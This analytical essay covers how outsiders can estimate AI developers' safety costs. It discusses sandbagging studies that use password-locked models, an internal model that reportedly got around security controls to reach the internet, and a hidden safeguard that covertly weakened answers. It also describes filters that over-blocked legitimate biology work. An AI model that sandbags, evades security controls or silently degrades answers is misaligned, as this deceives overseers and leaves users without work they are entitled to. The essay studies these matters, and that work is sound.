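Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's tax is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 percent, and that the company wants a regulator to believe a figure 4 points too high. If the regulator accepted exact figures, a company with a tax of 10 percent would report 14. The regulator would learn to subtract 4, the company would add more, and the exact figures would become useless. At best, the company can credibly say whether its tax is below or above 12 percent. The regulator then assumes the middle of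 the reported range, which is 6 for "below" and 26 for "above". A company with a tax of exactly 12 would like the regulator to believe 16, which is 10 points from both 6 and 26, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Companies with lower taxes do better by saying "below", and those with higher taxes by saying "above". If the company wanted to exaggerate by 10 points or more, the regulator couldn't trust even this rough message.

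A company can be more convincing if it does something that would be too expensive for a liar. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used the example of education, which can show employers that a worker is able even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder. The signal works when

$$\text{cost if the claim is true} < \text{gain from being believed} < \text{cost if the claim is false}$$

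An AI company could promise refunds to customers whose legitimate work its safeguards block. If being believed is worth $100 million, and the promise would cost $20 million with a low tax and $150 million with a high one, only a company with a low tax would make it.

A high tax is harder to signal. Holding back a finished model is some evidence of one, because a developer loses less money by waiting if the safe version would have sold badly anyway. But it also loses little by waiting if the model isn't ready or the chips are late. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining has this weakness as a signal.

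Outsiders can sometimes learn about a company's tax even when it publishes nothing. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove the quality of a product, buyers should assume the worst when the seller doesn't. Imagine four companies with taxes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. If none of them publishes its tax, customers assume the average, about 19 percent, so the companies with taxes of 5 and 10 percent gain by publishing theirs. The remaining two average 30 percent, so the company with a tax of 20 percent publishes too. Customers then know that the company that hasn't published has the highest tax.

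This reasoning mostly fails for the alignment tax. A company that never trained a proper helpful-only model may not know its own tax, and outsiders can't tell whether it knows. Even a company that knows the figure usually can't prove it before an agreement without revealing things that would help its competitors. The reasoning also requires everyone to agree on which figure is bad news, but a high tax puts off customers, while a low one weakens the company's case for relief from a rule or for binding its rivals. A company that deals with both customers and regulators may therefore prefer to say nothing, whether its tax is high or low.

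### Ways to distort a figure

A company that wants the tax to look high could build the safe version of its model badly. Huang and colleagues honestly measured a 31-point loss from crude refusal training, but a company could present a similar loss as an unavoidable effect of making a model safe. Outsiders could challenge that claim by showing that a better method reduces the loss, as later work did with smaller models.

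A company that wants a low figure could choose a weak baseline, or publish only tests on which the two versions score similarly. The best protection is to set the baseline and the tests before anyone sees the results. A company could also move costs between budgets, for instance by charging safety testing to product development. This leaves total spending unchanged, so an auditor who can see both budgets has a reasonable chance of noticing the shift.

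Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps. Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors about something important risks lawsuits and penalties. Anthropic's statements to investors should therefore be somewhat more credible than an essay by its chief executive.

Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could, is harder to catch. If the safe version sandbags, the tax looks too large, and if the helpful-only version does, the tax looks too small. A developer can train a model to sandbag, or a model can do it to serve a goal of its own. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out the basic difficulty that the tester may not know how well the model could do.

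### How well can testers detect sandbagging?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most informative test, a contest run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the safety organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

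The second team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and judging all three honest models to be sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half it would get by tossing a coin for each model.

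Training on a single correct answer to a test question did return every sandbagging model to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a tester may not need to know that to measure the tax. The tester could give both versions of a model the same brief training and compare their scores afterwards, although any remaining gap might partly reflect differences in how much each version learned from it.

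UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that training a model on perfect answers may not expose sandbagging on messy, open-ended tasks, where such answers are hard to write. These tasks matter most for a slowdown. Outside testers also often lack permission to train a model, and the methods that need only its answers proved largely ineffective.

Sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the contest than in real life in one respect, because the first team built it directly into the models. The paper likens this to "a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators". A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also be harder to restore to full performance than a model with a password. The results can't give a reliable detection rate because only one team looked for sandbagging, and it tested few models.

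Studies from 2026 have not found an easy alternative:

- **Asking the model.** *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.
- **Looking for scores below chance.** Psychologists use this test on people suspected of faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing earns about 25, and only about one guesser in a hundred would score 15 or less. Anyone who scores much lower probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small models told to do badly, but they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), studied that habit as a possible warning sign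 but cautions that a more sophisticated model might not show it.
- **Reading internal activity.** A research overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors of this kind vary from model to model and struggle to recognise new types of deception.

UK AISI has also searched its past test runs, which cover many models, for overt signs of sandbagging. It found none, though some models recognised that they were being tested or avoided tasks without openly refusing. This is mildly reassuring, but a deliberate sandbagger would try to avoid leaving overt signs.

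### Carmakers, Honda and the 1975 exhaust limits

At the end of 1970, the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90 percent in their 1975 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the limits by one year, but only if the carmakers showed that the technology wasn't available. Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler and two smaller applicants asked for the delay in spring 1972.

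The carmakers' evidence looked strong. According to Leventhal's (1973) judgment in their later appeal, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had done so over the required 50,000 miles. The EPA adjusted the data, predicted that the companies could comply, and refused the delay.

Honda then offered much simpler evidence, a working engine called the CVCC. It burned a thinner mixture of fuel and air and needed no catalytic converter, the device that most rivals were counting on to clean the exhaust. In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with the engine at its Michigan laboratory. Honda's *Introducing the CVCC* says that one had already run 50,000 miles, and that the engineers had put the engine in a Nissan body and added sandbags because Honda had no suitable car of its own. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported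 that the engine was the first to pass all the 1975 tests, and that Honda immediately dropped its request for a delay.

Detroit's engineers replied that the engine would waste fuel, lack power and be hard to adapt to large American cars. In *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Abernathy and Ronan (1980) concluded that tests by the EPA, Honda and others had disproved these objections.

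However, Honda's success didn't show that every company could comply by 1975. In its second ruling, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), the EPA said that Honda's cars passed "with ease" but accepted that the rest of the industry would need well over five years to switch to such engines. A rival's success can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but it is weaker evidence of what the change would cost everyone else.

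The EPA had to rule again because the carmakers won their appeal in February 1973. The court held that the carmakers had to produce the test data, since they had it, but that the EPA had to show its predictions were reliable. It had not done so. For example, the EPA had assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would fall by about a fifth as the cars aged, while the National Academy of Sciences had assumed they would rise to two and a half times their early level. The regulator's figures could be wrong too, even if it had no motive to exaggerate.

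For the new ruling, the EPA held more than two weeks of hearings, demanded internal documents and looked closely at how the carmakers had got their figures:

- **A harsh test.** Chrysler reported that up to 40 percent of its catalysts failed. It had tested them on driving cycles meant to overstress engine parts, which had broken about ten times as often as they did on the road.
- **A loose definition of failure.** Ford had counted five melted or cracked catalysts as failures. The EPA compared them with 14 others and found no significant difference in how well they worked, though so small a comparison could easily have missed one.
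- **A change of baseline.** Ford's 1975-type test cars used about as much fuel as the 1973 cars it had prepared for official tests. After questioning, Ford compared them with ordinary 1973 cars and reported a 3.9 percent loss. The EPA gave this little weight because Ford usually tuned its test cars differently from the ones it sold.
- **A different internal figure.** Chrysler's witness estimated that fuel economy would fall by 3 percent. An internal report from the previous autumn had predicted no loss. The witness said that later studies had changed the estimate, which may be true.

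The EPA also weighed what each witness stood to gain. It wrote that it might have discounted the carmakers' warnings about production problems if nobody else had made them. But two suppliers of catalyst parts gave similar warnings even though they would lose sales from a delay, and the EPA took their warnings seriously.

In April 1973 the EPA concluded that GM could be confident of meeting the full limits on at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford on 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester on 26 percent, and Chrysler on none. A single figure for the industry would have hidden these differences. The EPA put the extra cost at about $160 a car, with little or no loss of fuel economy, and granted the one-year delay because of the production risks. It set interim limits that would require catalysts on new cars in California.

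Time reported that the EPA expected carmakers to need catalysts on only 10 percent of 1975 cars sold elsewhere. According to the Congressional Record for 1975, introducing catalysts in that year's models achieved 83 percent of the final goal for cutting emissions. By then the carmakers were warning that the next limits would force them to stop making some models. According to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), President Ford asked Congress that June to keep the existing limits until 1981.

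Unlike outsiders to AI companies, the EPA had a fixed limit for each pollutant, a laboratory that could test any car, and the power to demand company records. But Honda came forward because passing the test would help it sell cars, and an AI company with a low tax might do the same. For that to work before an agreement, outsiders would need a safety standard and a set of ability tests that the company's competitors also accepted.

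### Do forecasts usually exaggerate the cost of regulation?

Later research only partly supports the idea that forecasts of regulatory costs are too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with results for 28 regulations. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three. But for rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as per car or per ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules had achieved less than expected, not because compliance was cheap. Unit costs were most clearly overestimated for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies find cheaper methods.

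In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 regulations and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they had underestimated it. These reviews mostly tested forecasts by regulators, who had less reason to inflate costs than the carmakers did. Outsiders can't use them to set a standard discount for an AI company's estimate of its own tax.

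## When have companies' claims about safety costs been disputed?

Critics have repeatedly disputed AI companies' claims about the cost of safety, and sometimes a company has changed course as a result. In the disputes below, outsiders never got the records they needed to work out the cost themselves.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The company could have used that computing power for products instead, so it was in effect agreeing to a large development tax.

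Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do, but did not address the team's access to computing power.

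Outsiders had little information beyond these accounts and didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20 percent every year, or whether its share would come evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

These readings imply very different amounts of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing, used 100 in the first year and then doubled its use every year. Over four years it would use 1,500 units. A fifth of the original amount is 20 units, or 1.3 percent of that total, while a fifth of everything is 300. In August 2024 Altman used the larger reading, describing the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources. But he also said it was for safety efforts across the whole company, so OpenAI could count much more than one team's research.

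An auditor could have settled the original question by checking the logs of the software that assigns chips to teams. OpenAI has not published those logs, and the dispute ended without a figure.

### One bill, two estimates of the burden

California's SB 1047, a bill debated in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train.

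On 21 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain, and that compliance looked feasible for companies like itself.

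Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions. He also pointed out that leaving California wouldn't exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. Neither company offered a cost estimate that outsiders could test.

Outsiders could still have narrowed the question by checking which of the bill's requirements each company had already promised to meet in its own safety policy. For the remaining requirements, every million dollars spent on paperwork and audits would have added less than 1 percent to the cost of training a covered model. So the direct cost was probably small, and the main disagreement was about legal liability and the effect on investment. No audit could have priced those in 2024, because they depended on what courts and investors would do later.

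The two companies may also have faced different burdens. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and got several. But OpenAI also had its own safety policy by then, so differences in existing practice don't obviously explain the gap.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Neither company's prediction was tested. California's 2025 law, SB 53, is narrower, so experience with it can't show who was right about SB 1047.

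### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links a model's abilities to the safeguards it must have. The company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in the third version, in February 2026, arguing that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone.

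Anthropic extended the argument in June, Quartz reported, saying that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation it thought necessary. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

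The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of nine complaints about the company in October. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The next month Zarkesh, a former employee who had led one of Anthropic's research infrastructure teams, cited the change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) as an example of safety policies giving way to competitive pressure. His other example was zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company doesn't store a business customer's prompts. Anthropic had decided to stop offering it, then reversed the decision. If Zarkesh is right about the reason, the reversal is evidence about cost, since it suggests that Anthropic wasn't willing to lose those customers' business.

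Anyone can compare the versions of the policy and see what Anthropic removed. The forecast behind the change is much harder to check, because it depends on how far ahead the company is, how long a pause would last and what its rivals would do. Amodei later estimated that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders can compare this estimate with release dates and test scores, though the gaps between the companies' unreleased models may be larger or smaller. If he is right, the leading company could lose its place by pausing for a few months, but probably not by pausing for a few weeks.

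The revised policy is still in force. Nine months after adopting it, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. The two decisions are compatible, since a company may be able to withstand a six-week delay but not an open-ended stop. But the old commitment had an advantage over a voluntary delay, because outsiders knew in advance when Anthropic had said it would stop and could have protested if it didn't.

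### How often did Claude Fable 5 block legitimate work?

The best-documented dispute is about the filters on Claude Fable 5. When the model came out in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they were triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions.

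Users found the filters much more intrusive than that figure suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, that the excessive blocking became a running joke, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Outside testers also found higher rates, roughly 8 to 35 percent of tasks.

These figures can all be true. If 4 percent of sessions involve biology and the filters trigger in all of them, Anthropic can correctly report 4 percent while a biologist finds the model useless for work. An average over all sessions also includes many casual conversations that would never trigger a filter.

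The 5 percent counts justified interventions along with mistaken ones, so it isn't an error rate either. To get an error rate, someone has to examine a sample of blocked requests and decide which were harmless.

Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filters in August, and in its own tests the filters then intervened about 85 percent less often, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If every request Anthropic stopped blocking was harmless, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology blocks were mistakes by its own later standard. The true share may be lower, since Anthropic may have decided to accept a little more risk. The filters still block subjects such as virology and toxicology.

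Outsiders could have checked much of this without Anthropic's help. Anyone with an account could have submitted the same few hundred harmless biology questions in June and again in August, and counted how often the system sent them to the weaker model. They couldn't have reproduced the 5 percent figure, which depends on what all of Anthropic's customers were doing.

Anthropic disclosed in its system card a safeguard under which the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Testers can count refusals, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like one from a weaker model. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed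 the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

This safeguard is also a poor example of a sacrifice, because it hindered people who might build competing models. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argued a few days later that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Whether or not commercial advantage was the motive here, outsiders estimating a safeguard's net cost have to subtract what the company gains from it.

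Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It could presumably have spent the summer improving the filters first. By releasing early, it accepted a greater loss of performance, much of which fell on users, in return for a shorter delay.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced several interruptions to their own work. They differ a good deal in what stopped.

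| Company and month | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, late summer | Some training, and development of new product features | Reassigned teams could return once they met set security criteria |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
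| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | First 14 days after training |

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. She adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down has competitive costs, but outsiders can't test that claim without an amount.

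The critics mostly objected that the measures were too weak or too unpredictable, not that the companies had invented these costs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

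Outsiders don't know how much of the September pause counts as alignment tax, meaning the extra time OpenAI took beyond what a developer with no interest in safety would have taken. Even such a developer would want to know how a model had got past its security, if only to protect its own secrets.

OpenAI's published training losses can't settle the dispute. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, the loss falls by 0.156 a year, so 11 days of progress lowers it by about 0.005. An outsider might be able to look for a shortfall of that size if they knew exactly when the next model was due and how good it should have been. Without the original schedule, a model that arrives 11 days late looks the same as one that arrives on time. The August pause wouldn't appear in these figures, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

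Training resumed on 1 October under new rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. If this restriction slows the work even slightly, it could eventually cost more than the pause did, but its cost has received much less attention.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, or trained parameters. He said six weeks was very substantial in such a close race. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he did not attribute the decision to any particular incident and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

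Forum readers questioned the announcement within hours. Commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether there was any way to know if the pause was "safety-washing", meaning presenting an ordinary business decision as a sacrifice. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. The prospect of a whistleblower offers some protection, but it depends on an employee who knows the schedule and is willing to speak.

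Outsiders apparently learned of the original November start date only when Amodei said that it had slipped. Press reports of the delay mention no earlier announcement of it.

Even a genuine six-week delay to pretraining may delay the finished model by less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining takes 12 weeks and the staff who do the next stage are busy with another model until week 16. On the original schedule, the pretrained model would have waited four weeks for them. If pretraining starts six weeks late, the model is ready in week 18, so the next stage starts only two weeks late. An outsider would therefore need the staff schedule too to calculate the real delay. Anthropic can also use the chips for other work while pretraining is delayed.

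Anthropic also benefits from better security for its weights, which protects its most valuable asset from competitors as well as protecting the public from whoever might steal them. A developer that cared only about profit might have paid for some of that security. The time spent on alignment is easier to count as a tax, but Amodei didn't say how the six weeks of delay were divided between alignment and security.

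### What does a 14-day wait cost?

In the same essay, Amodei said that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. Parekh reports that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, and that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

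A 14-day wait doesn't set research back by 14 days, because capability researchers can presumably go on using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work twice as fast as they would unaided and the new one 2.2 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model they do 28 days' worth of unaided work. With the new model they would have needed

$$\frac{28}{2.2}\approx 12.7\text{ days}$$

They therefore lose about 1.3 days by waiting. If the new model made them four times as fast, they would lose seven days. The loss depends on how much better each model is than the last at AI research, which outsiders can't know without measurements from inside the company. Anthropic might have spent some of the two weeks testing the new model anyway, which would reduce the loss.

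The other steps on Parekh's list could easily cost more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders can see whether it keeps to the pause, but not which model it would have released or when.

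Zarkesh calls the delay and the transfers meaningful unilateral sacrifices. Praise from a critic is usually more credible than a company's own account. But he had left Anthropic about three months earlier, so he probably had no inside knowledge of the November schedule.

### The share price went up

Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so investors could react to the delay immediately. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. If investors had seen the delay as a serious commercial loss, the price should have fallen, so the rise is at least some evidence that they did not.

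It doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. Investors may have thought that only a company comfortably ahead could risk waiting, or that Amodei's proposals made rules for its rivals more likely. They may also have been reacting to an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published that day, which proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems should become.

The shares were also unusually volatile and had traded for only six days before the announcement. In the previous week they fell below the $83 offer price, then closed on Friday at about $92, more than a tenth above it. A large move on one more day is therefore weak evidence of the announcement's effect. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over many such announcements, but there has been only one.

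### "Given up revenue"

To Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic had given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, Mowshowitz replied that the company's record was mixed and some of its choices were forced. The two had already been over this ground in October, when Amodei answered Calvin's nine complaints with his own list of costly decisions. It included:

- support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular
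- strong biological safeguards
- delaying the release of Mythos
- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

He argued that decisions like these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agreed that they had come at substantial cost, and didn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, in ways not obvious to the public.

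Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree less than it first seems, since Amodei's claim is about what the decisions cost and Mowshowitz mainly doubts whether Anthropic had a choice. An outsider would need to answer both questions to work out the alignment tax.

Most of the decisions on the list also fall outside the alignment tax as defined here. Lobbying for a law and giving away stock may cost a great deal, but they don't make a particular model safer. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is a decision about customers, and it is the only item for which Amodei has given a rough amount. In a February 2026 statement, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. An auditor could check that figure against past invoices fairly easily, but it doesn't measure the cost of aligning a model.

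The biological safeguards and the Mythos delay do count towards the safety tax, but people have interpreted the delay in opposite ways. Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei counts the lost sales as a sacrifice. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics saw the company's startling announcements as a business strategy. The call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Both interpretations could be partly right, because a company that withholds a model can lose sales and still gain a reputation for having the most powerful one.

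### What the disputes have in common

In each case the company gave outsiders a number or a prediction without the baseline needed to interpret it. OpenAI promised a share of an undisclosed total, and Anthropic announced a delay to an unpublished schedule. Anthropic's filter figure was an average over sessions that only Anthropic could see. Each of these statements could mislead even if it was true. Outsiders didn't prove that any of them was a lie, though according to the available accounts OpenAI didn't keep its pledge.

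Critics had the most success when customers could see the cost. Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible within days of the launch and loosened the biology filters within two months. When the cost was internal to the company, critics had to rely on former employees, who knew more than other outsiders but couldn't publish the underlying records.

Companies could fix part of this problem without an agreement. Before deciding whether to delay, a company could write down when it expects to start training its next model and publish a digital commitment to the document, like those proposed for data-centre records. If it then delayed, it could reveal the document to prove that it had written down the original date in advance. A company could cheat by always writing down an early date, but it would have to keep revealing old schedules to get credit for its delays. Outsiders would then see how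 often it had missed those dates for other reasons. They would still have to rely on the company's own explanation for each delay.

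## What can evaluators inside the companies establish?

Evaluators inside the companies could probably estimate a range for the cost of a single safety measure. Some have already seen the kind of internal records that outsiders lacked in the disputes over OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's delays. But their published assignments are about risk rather than cost, and they have used those records mainly to judge how dangerous the companies' models are and how fast the models are improving.

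### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access, as Amodei had pledged in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members got company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

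Anthropic named two other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, presumably covers biological risks. The consulting firm Accenture will assess alignment, attack the models to find weaknesses, and test their safeguards, mostly through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled how to fund them.

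The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

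METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. This guess is the part most like an estimate of the alignment tax, because it compares how fast Anthropic moved with how fast it would have moved without AI. The internal data let METR rule out one rival explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. But METR had to use judgement to divide the credit among the remaining causes, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the answer. An estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without its safety work would probably be just as uncertain.

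The assessment did show that an insider can catch a misleading figure. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator could check a public statement about the cost of safety in the same way, by comparing it with the company's internal estimate. This would take little time and no second model, but it would work only if the company had made an estimate.

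METR has disagreed with Anthropic on matters of judgement too. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report, with an appendix on how the versions differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

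Readers still can't check most of the November assessment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the terms reported in October limited redactions to predefined categories. The assessment may have followed older terms because work on it had begun in August.

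### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz calls the four organizations good choices but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each assessor gets access to only some internal resources, depending on what its evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

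OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR chooses its own priorities within that run and can sample from the relevant checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

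The difference between the access promised and the access in the terms would matter for measuring cost. An evaluator with an employee's access might come across a planning document with the original start date of a delayed training run. An evaluator who receives only what the agreed assessment needs would have to know that the document existed and persuade OpenAI that it was relevant.

Even narrow access can be useful. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, with a similar result.

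### Apollo's case for access, and its four claims

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is no longer enough, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, which testing the model alone doesn't reveal. And models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that testing the final version couldn't have caught an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

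Much of this also applies to cost, because measuring the effect of safety training requires comparing earlier versions of a model. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which a third party studies intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. An evaluator with that access would also have much of what it needs to estimate the performance tax.

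At OpenAI, Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will try to verify or falsify four claims:
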